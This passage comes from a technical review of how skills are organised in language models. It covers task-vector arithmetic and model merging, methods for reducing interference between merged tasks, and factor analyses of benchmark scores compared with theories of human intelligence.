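Even so, the matrices were useful for choosing training data. For several target tasks, Sachdeva and colleagues trained the 7B model on a mixture of the tasks that had helped the target most, and this worked better than a random mixture. On jigsaws and locating objects, it even worked better than training on the target task itself. A fine-tuning matrix can therefore predict the effects of further training, but it doesn't show why they occur.

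### Arithmetic with weights

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, whereas in-context task vectors come from activations.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding and subtracting task vectors can change what a model does without further training. The experiments mainly used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and eight image-recognition tasks. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the large loss came from the task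 vector's direction and not just its size.

Adding works through the formula

θ(merged) = θ(before) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

where λ sets the strength. Merging two tasks in this way kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

They also combined task vectors by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews without using Yelp labels, they took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting Amazon text. A small language model edited this way reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after training on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% after training on Yelp labels. In the largest model, the gain over training on Amazon labels alone was 0.1 points. The gain in the small model suggests that part of what changes when a model learns to classify reviews can be separated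 from what changes when it learns a particular kind of text.

Most pairs of task vectors were close to orthogonal. The highest cosine similarities were between tasks that people would also group together, such as recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, or two tasks with satellite images. Task vectors can therefore also be used to make a map, with cosine similarities in place of transfer scores.

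*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why adding weights can combine abilities. It found that a model with two added task vectors has activations close to the sum of those in two models with one task vector each. This does not explain why the summed activations should work for both tasks. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that merged CLIP models became less accurate when linear approximations replaced the original models, so the network is not simply behaving like a linear function of its weights.

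### Interference

Interference occurs when the weight changes for one task worsen the merged model's performance on another. Suppose task A changes two weights by (0.3, 0.2) and task B changes them by (0.1, −0.4). The changes to the first weight have the same sign, but the changes to the second partly cancel, leaving −0.2, which suits neither task.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method that deals with such conflicts in three steps:

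1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the changes and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.

In the example, if trimming removes nothing, the first weight changes by 0.2, the average of 0.3 and 0.1. The total for the second weight is negative, so the method discards task A's 0.2 and keeps task B's −0.4.

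Comparing weights one by one ignores how they work together in a layer. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, therefore treated each layer's change as a matrix Δ and split it into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in its output, with strength σ. Most parts contribute little to accuracy. When the researchers kept only 3% of the parts for each of 20 image tasks, average accuracy fell by 1.5%.

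The interference score in *Task Singular Vectors* is the size of the matrix

(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)

U and V contain the output and input directions from all the tasks, Σ contains their strengths, and I is the identity matrix. If all the output directions are at right angles to each other, UᵀU equals I and the score is zero. The score is also zero if all the input directions are at right angles, so tasks interfere on this measure only if they overlap in both their input and output directions.

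The researchers then dropped the weaker parts and made the remaining directions orthogonal before merging. In the smallest CLIP model, this raised the share of accuracy kept from 76.5% to 92.3% for eight tasks, and from 66.8% to 84.3% for 20. Without dropping the weaker parts, the shares rose only to 82.6% and 69.9%.

A high interference score can be a sign of sharing. If two tasks need exactly the same change, adding their vectors applies it twice, which may be too much. The score was highest in the early layers, and the researchers suggest that these layers compute features many tasks use.

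Overlap between tasks doesn't always do harm. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues found that merged models improved more on a task when the main directions of the merged weight change were aligned with those of the task's own weight change. If two tasks overlap and need compatible changes, the merged change can be aligned with both.

### Two reasons for a successful merge

Two tasks can merge well because they need the same change or because they need changes to separate parts of the model. Suppose task A needs the change (1, 0) to a pair of weights and task B needs (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1), which works for both tasks if neither depends on the other's weight. If both tasks instead need (1, 0), averaging their vectors gives (1, 0), which also works for both. The merge succeeds in both cases, but the tasks depend on the same weight only in the second.

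Both explanations have some support. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes successful addition as depending on tasks using roughly orthogonal parts of weight space. But Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, cite earlier work finding that merging usually preserves knowledge that all the models learned and tends to lose knowledge that only one learned.

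The best strength λ hints at whether two tasks need the same change. In the example, it is 0.5 when they do and 1 when they need separate changes. Real models may work well over a range of strengths, so it is more informative to add task A's vector alone and test the model on task B. Performance on B should improve as much as it would from B's own vector if the tasks need the same change, and stay the same if they need separate changes. Ilharco and colleagues mention one case in which the vector for handwritten digits improved the recognition of house numbers. The vectors for these two tasks also had one of the highest cosine similarities.

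As a further check, researchers could subtract A's vector from the model's weights and test the model on B. If performance on B drops more than it does after subtracting random vectors of the same size, the two tasks probably depend on some of the same weights. Repeating this for every pair would produce a subtraction matrix to compare with the ablation matrix of Han and colleagues.

A low cosine between two task vectors doesn't show that the tasks need different skills. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to carry out tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. One copy trained on the easiest tasks and another on medium-difficulty tasks. The two sets presumably need many of the same skills, but the copies' task vectors had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10, although 65% of the weights they changed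 were the same ones.

McClendon found that this cosine was well above what random LoRA updates would give and well below the cosine between two stages of the same training run. Comparing two separate runs on the same tasks would be more useful. If their cosine were also near 0.1, the low value would reflect the many ways of learning a skill rather than a difference between the tasks.

The merged models completed about as many tasks as a model trained on both difficulty levels together. All the trained models scored 12% to 16%, compared with 6.6% for the original model. The 168 test tasks may be too few to reveal moderate differences between the trained models.

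### Predicting which models merge well

Researchers disagree about whether the success of a merge depends on the particular pair of tasks or mainly on each task separately. As with steering, only effects specific to a pair would help to map skills.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged all 190 pairs of 20 fine-tuned image models, using five methods. Before merging, they calculated 28 measures for each pair, including the cosine of the task vectors, the overlap of their singular vectors and the similarity of the models' activations. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict how much accuracy the merged model would keep. For pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, predictions correlated with results at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and model, so the measures accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation.

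The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients, which describe how each model's error would change if its weights changed slightly. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15 on average, while leaving out the direct comparisons of task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01. The smaller drop doesn't show that task vectors contain little information, because the measures of singular-vector overlap come from the same weight changes.

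The activation measures added almost nothing in one model and about 0.06 in the other. But this is a weak test of whether an activation map could predict merging, because the researchers compared only average activations in the last layer of the image encoder.

Pairs whose strongest input directions overlapped tended to merge better. This seems to conflict with *Task Singular Vectors*, where overlap was harmful, but that paper's overlap score also takes the output directions into account. Two tasks that respond to the same features may need either compatible or conflicting changes to the output.

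Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability is mainly a property of each fine-tuned update. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one fact at a time, producing 639 updates that each corrected a wrong answer. They repeatedly merged each update with 50 others chosen at random and checked whether the answer was still right. Some corrections nearly always lasted and others rarely did. Corrections lasted more often when the original model had given the right answer a probability close to that of its top answer. A small change is enough to correct such an answer, so the correction can last even if merging weakens the update.

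They found a similar pattern across 81 language tasks in Mistral 7B, where tasks the original model already performed accurately did better after merging. This result is less informative, because a merge that erased the update would return the model to its original accuracy. Tasks with a high starting score would then seem more mergeable even if nothing from their fine-tuning survived.

Rahamim and colleagues tested whether the partners matter by merging updates that had survived every merge with partners of varying mergeability. The updates remained stable whatever the partners. But these were the most robust updates, so they were the least likely to show an effect. Weaker updates might survive with some partners and not with others. Averaging over 50 random partners also hides the effect of any particular one, so the results don't rule out the pair effects that Zhou and colleagues looked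 for.

### What training on a task changes

Fine-tuning mainly changes whatever keeps a model from doing well on the training examples, and it may hardly change a mechanism that already works. Suppose a model reads English well but is poor at multiplication and geography. Training on word problems would mostly change its multiplication, and training on geography questions would mostly add facts. The two task vectors could be orthogonal even though the model uses the same machinery to read both kinds of question. Disabling that machinery in the original model would harm both tasks, showing that they share a mechanism even when their task vectors are orthogonal.

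Training can also use information that the model already has. In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) tested this in RoBERTa, an older language model. They took activations from a layer of the original model, used a linear map to convert them into the fine-tuned model's last-layer activations, and passed the result to the fine-tuned model's classifier. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this method was 96.8% accurate, compared with 100% for full fine-tuning. On recognising emotions in tweets, it was only 66.0% accurate, compared with 91.4%.

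For HANS, a linear map could therefore extract nearly all the information that the fine-tuned model needed from what was already present in the original model. For emotions, fine-tuning seems to have done more than make existing information easier to use. Like a probe, the linear map can't show that the original model was using the information it extracts.

Training on task A can improve task B through something that the original model didn't use for either task. For example, a model fine-tuned on product reviews may learn to finish its answers and so do better at maths, but this gain doesn't show that the original model used the same mechanism to judge reviews and solve equations.

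Researchers could test the connection by combining fine-tuning with ablation. They would first find the neurons that matter for both tasks A and B in the original model, then fine-tune it on A and measure the gain on B. They would then restore those neurons' original weights and, separately, those of the same number of other neurons in the same layers. If restoring the shared neurons removed much more of the gain, the transfer would depend on parts that the original model already used for both tasks.

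## Factor analysis of benchmark scores

Factor analysis looks for factors behind the benchmark scores of many models, whereas probes, ablation and fine-tuning can each map a single model. Studies of language models have found between one and eight factors. Much of this variation comes from which models and benchmarks the researchers included and how they decided when to stop adding factors, so the number of factors is weak evidence of how many skills the models have.

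### The factor model

Researchers first rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. They then assume that each model's scores follow the equation

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of the model's scores, f is the list of its levels on the unobserved factors, and L is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. A loading shows how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. If the loading is 0.9, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, other things being equal. The last term, e, covers chance errors and anything specific to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format.

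If the factors are uncorrelated, squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. We get the correlation between two benchmarks by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. Researchers start with the correlations and estimate the loadings from them.

Suppose that scores on law and medicine have a correlation of 0.72, law and coding 0.63, and medicine and coding 0.56. If a single factor explains all three, with loadings a for law, b for medicine and c for coding, then ab = 0.72, ac = 0.63 and bc = 0.56. Therefore

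a² = (0.72 × 0.63)/0.56 = 0.81

so a is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for b and 0.7 for c. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three benchmarks, or 65% on average.

The perfect fit is not evidence that a single skill exists, because three benchmarks give only three correlations, just enough to calculate three loadings. A single factor would have fitted almost any three positive correlations. With four benchmarks, a single factor can fail to fit, because four loadings have to account for six correlations.

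Many studies use principal component analysis instead. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this amounts to leaving out the term e, which mixes the quirks of individual benchmarks into the components. Principal component analysis also gives higher percentages of explained variance. In the example, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, while the factor accounts for 65%.

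### Rotating the factors

The same correlations can support different sets of factors. Suppose two maths benchmarks each have loadings of 0.7 on a first factor and 0.5 on a second, while two reading benchmarks each have loadings of 0.7 and −0.5. The first factor looks like general ability, and the second like a contrast between maths and reading. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the maths benchmarks loadings of 0.85 and 0.14, and the reading benchmarks loadings of 0.14 and 0.85. The factors now look like a maths skill and a reading skill, with no general ability.

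Both versions imply a correlation of 0.74 between two benchmarks of the same kind and 0.24 between a maths benchmark and a reading one, so no amount of data could favour either. In general, multiplying L by a rotation matrix Q leaves the implied correlations unchanged, because

(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

Researchers usually pick a rotation that gives each benchmark a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others, because such factors are easier to name. This tends to split up a general factor. Researchers can also allow the factors to correlate. In the example, a maths factor and a reading factor with a correlation of 0.32 would fit equally well, and only that correlation would reflect the general ability.

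All of this applies to exploratory factor analysis, in which the data determine every loading. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers set some loadings to zero in advance, for example to stop a maths factor from affecting reading scores, and test whether the restricted model still fits the data.

### When to stop adding factors

Most rules for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each principal component captures, in units of one benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below 1 captures less variance than a single benchmark has. In the example with law, medicine and coding, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, so the rule keeps one factor.

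In parallel analysis, researchers generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the factors with larger eigenvalues than those from the random data. This rule and Kaiser's can give very different numbers of factors when there are few models per benchmark. Random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest above 3. If one real factor explained half the variance in every benchmark and the rest was noise, Kaiser's rule would give about eight factors and parallel analysis would give one.

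### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and found three correlated factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next token; 31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling.

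The sample of 29 models was too small to trust the details, and standard measures of fit were poor. The reasoning factor depends mostly on two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scored above 1.04. A second, Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same factors, but it used the same models. The reasoning factor may reflect how OpenAI trained that one model more than a skill that varies across models in general.

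Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. They expected 12 tests to divide into four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, this division did not fit the scores acceptably, but a general factor with one narrower factor for reading and specialist knowledge did. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with a typical 40% to 50% in people. But several of the 12 tests were sections of MMLU, so their shared multiple-choice format may have raised the figure for models.

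Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. Two language models proposed names for them, based on the tasks with the highest loadings:

- General language understanding
- Fine-grained entailment and bias
- Reading and summarising documents
- Truthful instruction following
- Specialist knowledge
- Social and ethical judgement
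- Precision and faithful summarising
- Graduate-level reasoning

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Models per benchmark | How they chose the number | Factors |
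|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 1.1 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 49 | Theory, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 1.4 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 16 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

### Why the numbers differ

Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule with fewer than two models per benchmark, conditions under which the rule overcounts factors. Some of their factors may not be noise. The document factor, for example, has loadings of about 0.8 or higher on eight tasks, nearly all of which involve reading supplied text. But the highest loading on the social and ethical factor is only 0.38, which amounts to 14% of one task's variance.

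They also tested whether the factors were stable by leaving out 30% of the models at random, and the factors moved by less than 14 degrees. But each reduced sample still shared all its models with the full one, and they rotated each new solution to match the original before comparing them. Fitting the factors separately on two halves of the models would be a harder test.

Rotation may also account for part of the difference. Maimon and colleagues kept their factors uncorrelated, so a general factor could be present in their data but spread over several of the eight. In their comparison of 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A plain average of the task scores had a correlation of 0.86. Dividing performance into eight skills therefore didn't help predict what people prefer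 overall, although it might still help in choosing a model for a particular job.

The choice of benchmarks limits how many factors can appear. As the example with law, medicine and coding suggests, establishing a factor takes about three benchmarks, so Haznitrama and colleagues could hardly have found more than three factors with ten benchmarks. Their use of parallel analysis probably mattered less. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, the other nine components together account for at most 2.5 benchmarks' worth of variance, so Kaiser's rule would probably have kept one factor as well.

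Their own tests suggest that a wider selection might reveal a separate factor. They gave ten models Raven's matrices, a visual pattern puzzle that involves working out the missing piece of a grid. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns. The second figure comes from just six models, so it is only a hint. *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes the conflicting numbers of factors partly to test collections that do not cover enough different abilities.

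A benchmark can also share a factor with different benchmarks in different studies. Burnell and colleagues found that GSM8K loaded at 0.96 on a reasoning factor that also included TruthfulQA and a test of social bias. Maimon and colleagues found that its highest loadings were 0.46 on a specialist knowledge factor, which also included medical questions, and 0.39 on a precision factor.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models sampled. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI warns that including old and new models in the same sample raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in much the same order on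 almost any test. A general factor from such a sample may largely measure progress over time. Repeating the analysis on models released within a few months of each other would show how much of the factor remains.

### Model size

Differences in model size could also produce a general factor, just as they could make scores in French and chess rise together. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between questions about penguins in a table and questions about coloured objects, which both require looking up attributes in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between understanding sports and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims.

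When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the mean correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

An ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the number that parallel analysis suggested, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained only 47% of the variation in this factor, so Kearns's conclusion that the factor is a proxy for size is too strong. The amount and quality of training data could explain much of the rest, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in both.

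Kearns then built a model in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores:

f = w·log(n) + residual

x = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters in the language model and w contains the effect of size on each factor. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. It stays near the guessing rate for weak models, then rises, and levels off near 100%. Apart from constants, the transformed score is

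log((accuracy − guessing rate)/(1 − accuracy))

With both changes, the dominant factor was replaced by three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But the transformation seems to be responsible for the change, because transforming the scores without using any information about size produced nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

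The first factor has its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several changes. Scores on these factors begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, so the factors may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones, as transfer between probes sometimes does.

Kearns also tested how well the factors predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task, and predicted the highest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. Earlier work on "observational scaling laws" uses principal components to forecast scores.

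The new model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, working out when someone was free during the day, accounted for 70% of the average advantage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Kearns calculated the principal components from untransformed scores. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it indicates that scores on other tasks contain much information about a model that its size does not.

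Many models on such leaderboards are slightly altered versions of others, which could also inflate the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac removed most of their sample because of these near-copies, although their results hardly changed between samples of 591 and 2,415 models. Parallel analysis treats every model as independent, so with 4,395 models, even a small peculiarity of one popular family could be counted as a factor.

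### Comparing models with people

Factor analysis comes from the study of human intelligence, and researchers often borrow that field's categories too. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those categories fit language models. They ran 54 open models from 23 families on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which they sorted into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning, and metacognition (judging one's own answers).

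Parallel analysis kept two dimensions. The first accounted for 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the first dimension's share fell to 27%, but there were still two dimensions. The second could change considerably when they resampled the model families.

They tested whether the five psychological groups helped predict task scores. Leaving out one model family at a time, they first predicted each task's score from the first component of the other 12 tasks. Adding information from the other tasks in the same group lowered the error by 3%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. They also tried all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychological groups.

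A failure like this could mean the test was too weak to detect real groups. To check, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those they measured in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of the random groupings matched the true one. These models' scores therefore probably follow the psychological groups less strongly than people's scores do, although the test could have missed weaker groups.

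A direct comparison with people is less conclusive. Hou and colleagues had data on five of the tasks from 345 people who had done all five. In people, correlations were on average 0.16 higher between tasks from the same group than between tasks from different groups. In models, they were 0.02 lower. The difference of 0.18 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.37, so it could be due to chance.

Correlations between individual pairs of tasks illustrate how the structure of skills might differ between people and models. Digit span (repeating a list of digits) and n-back (spotting a letter that matches one from a few steps earlier) both test working memory, and their correlation was 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. The correlation between digit span and the Stroop task (naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word) was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models.

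Part of the contrast may come from adapting the tasks to text. The models still had the digits and earlier letters in their input while answering, so they did not have to remember them. No people took the text versions. A test that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a model.

### What remains after general capability

If a general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, the remaining variation may show where models specialise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, competition maths and software engineering.

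In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the later ones were consistent with noise. The second component gave high weights to agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, such as office work or operating a computer. It gave negative weights to video understanding and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems. The five lowest-scoring models on this component were all from OpenAI, and the five highest-scoring were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the paper's title.

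The researchers had to fill many gaps in the data, because developers and testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. They estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened both components. This method makes a model that is good on some benchmarks look good on others, and if the most similar models come from the same developer, it also makes that developer's models look more alike.

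Epoch AI considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

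The second component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become equally strong at advanced maths. But a deep ability could coexist with some specialisation, so a borderline component does not rule one out. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model in one ability and testing whether unrelated ones also improve. The fine-tuning matrices in the previous section do this on a small scale, though their results mix real transfer with effects such as longer answers.

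Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) tracks the same pattern in newer models, using a separate index for each subject. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths as a typical model with a general index of 160 (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Most generations of Claude scored above their general index on software engineering and below it on maths. The advantage in software engineering has lasted, but the gap in maths may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index.

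If it does close, the "Claudiness" component could shrink or change its meaning simply because Anthropic trained its models on more maths, without any change in how much maths and coding have in common inside a model.

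## Do internal maps and benchmark factors agree?

A benchmark factor describes how models differ from one another, and an internal map describes how tasks are related inside one model. Two invented cases show that neither can be inferred from the other.

### Two invented cases

Suppose every model uses separate sets of neurons for arithmetic and translation, and both skills improve with training scale, the amount of data and computation used to train the model. If scores and training scale are measured in standard deviations, and each score is 0.9 times training scale plus independent noise, the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If other benchmarks also follow training scale, factor analysis will put all the benchmarks on one factor. Yet disabling the arithmetic neurons would not affect translation, and the two scores would be uncorrelated among models with the same training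 scale.

Suppose that every model uses one mechanism to keep track of who did what in a long text, and that it adds 40 points to a model's score on each of two tests, one about contracts and one about novels. The rest of the first score comes from knowledge of law, and the rest of the second from knowledge of fiction. These vary independently across models, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Disabling the shared mechanism would lower a model's score by 40 points on both tests. But the two scores are uncorrelated across models, because the mechanism adds the same 40 points for every model.

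A factor would appear if researchers added an equal number of older models that lack the mechanism. The mechanism would then contribute 0 in half of the sample and 40 in the other half, for a variance of 400. The specific knowledge has a variance of 100, so the correlation would rise from 0 to 400/500 = 0.8, although nothing inside the original models had changed.

### Differences between people and processes within a person

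Psychologists face the same gap when they use many people's test scores to explain how one person thinks. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their test scores, but they reject the inference that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. A cause has to vary with its effect, but a standard factor model gives each person one fixed level of intelligence.

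They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, searches his memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. In their view, saying that a less intelligent Einstein would have scored lower only means that a different, less intelligent person would have scored lower.

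Height, by contrast, works the same way within a person as it does between people. If Einstein wore platform shoes, he could reach the same shelves as a taller person. Researchers could test whether a supposed ability in language models works this way by strengthening it in one model and checking whether that model's scores then resemble those of models that already had more of it.

Weinberger objected that a factor can't be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015) credits this argument, in the reply *What is causal about individual differences?*, with spelling out the strong assumptions behind factor models. If Weinberger is right, the claim that a general factor causes benchmark scores is also a claim about individual models, which correlations between models can't test.

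In 2004, the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out two conditions under which results about differences between people also hold for each person over time. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) summarise them in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. The process has to be stationary, so that, for example, scores show no trend over time, and homogeneous, meaning that the same process governs everyone. If either condition fails, the two kinds of result can be opposite. People who type faster, for instance, tend to make fewer errors because they are better typists, but making one person type faster leads to more errors.

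Language models violate the first condition during training, because most of their scores rise together. A factor analysis of successive versions of one model would therefore probably find a general factor even if all its skills were separate. A finished model has no such trend because its weights no longer change, but this leaves only the variation between questions or between experimental interventions.

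Homogeneity is harder to judge. Han and colleagues found that mostly the same pairs of tasks shared neurons in all six of their models, which suggests that the models are organised similarly. But in the attention-head map, CommonsenseQA had seven different sets of partner tasks across nine models. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which most people had different factor structures, yet a model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people extremely well. So hundreds of language models could yield a single factor even if skills were arranged differently in each.

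### A general factor without a general ability

Two theories from research on human intelligence explain how a general factor could arise without a general ability. The older one is Godfrey Thomson's. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Thomson had realised by 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. In his model, the mind contains many small elements called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

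Suppose that the bonds vary independently between people and contribute equally to any test that uses them. If one test uses a share p of all the bonds and another uses a share q, the correlation between them is about

√(pq) = √p × √q

This has the same form as a single-factor model, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the previous section's example, one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 explained the correlations between law, medicine and coding. Thomson's model gives the same correlations if law uses 81% of the bonds, medicine 64% and coding 49%.

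Thomson's model and the general-factor model of his rival Charles Spearman assume different causes for the same pattern of scores. In Thomson's model, if ten tests each use a random half of the bonds, every pair of tests has a correlation of about 0.5, and one factor explains half the variance in each test. Yet only about one bond in a thousand serves all ten. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

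Tredoux (2025) is more critical of Thomson's model, noting that Thomson disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically works and arguing that it only restates Spearman's ideas. This criticism is strong when correlations are the only evidence, but in a language model, ablation could distinguish the two theories. Disabling a general mechanism should harm every task, while disabling a few bonds should harm a mix of tasks that depends on which bonds are disabled.

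The neuron lists from Han and colleagues can be used to roughly test whether the most important neurons could be Thomson's bonds. When two tests use the same number of bonds, their correlation equals the fraction of bonds they share. Tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains, which would give correlations of only 0.23 and 0.06. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The lists contain only the top 0.1% of neurons, so the true overlap may be larger. But the top neurons alone overlap too little to produce a strong general factor unless something else, such as training scale, makes them improve together.

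The other theory, mutualism, comes from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They showed that positive correlations between all tests can arise purely because cognitive processes help one another grow during development. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges vocabulary. In a simple version with two processes, their final levels are

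x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂

x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

Here K is the level that a process would reach alone, and c is how much each process gains from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally between people, the correlation between the final levels is 2c/(1 + c²). Even a modest c of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55.

Something similar could happen when a language model trains on code and logic. Learning one might make the other easier to learn, even if the finished model uses separate neurons for each. Ablating neurons in the finished model would then not reveal a connection that mattered throughout training.

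Borsboom and Haslbeck recommend working out what a precise theory predicts both within individuals and between them, because evidence at each level can then rule theories out. Much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer, for example, came from comparing people. For two skills A and B, the theories predict:

| Explanation of the correlation | Does it remain at equal training scale? | Does disabling A's parts harm B? | Does more training on A improve B? |
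|---|---|---|---|
| Scale drives separate mechanisms | No | No | No |
| One shared mechanism varies between models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training improves that mechanism |
| A and B use overlapping sets of bonds | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the overlap | Yes, in proportion to the overlap |
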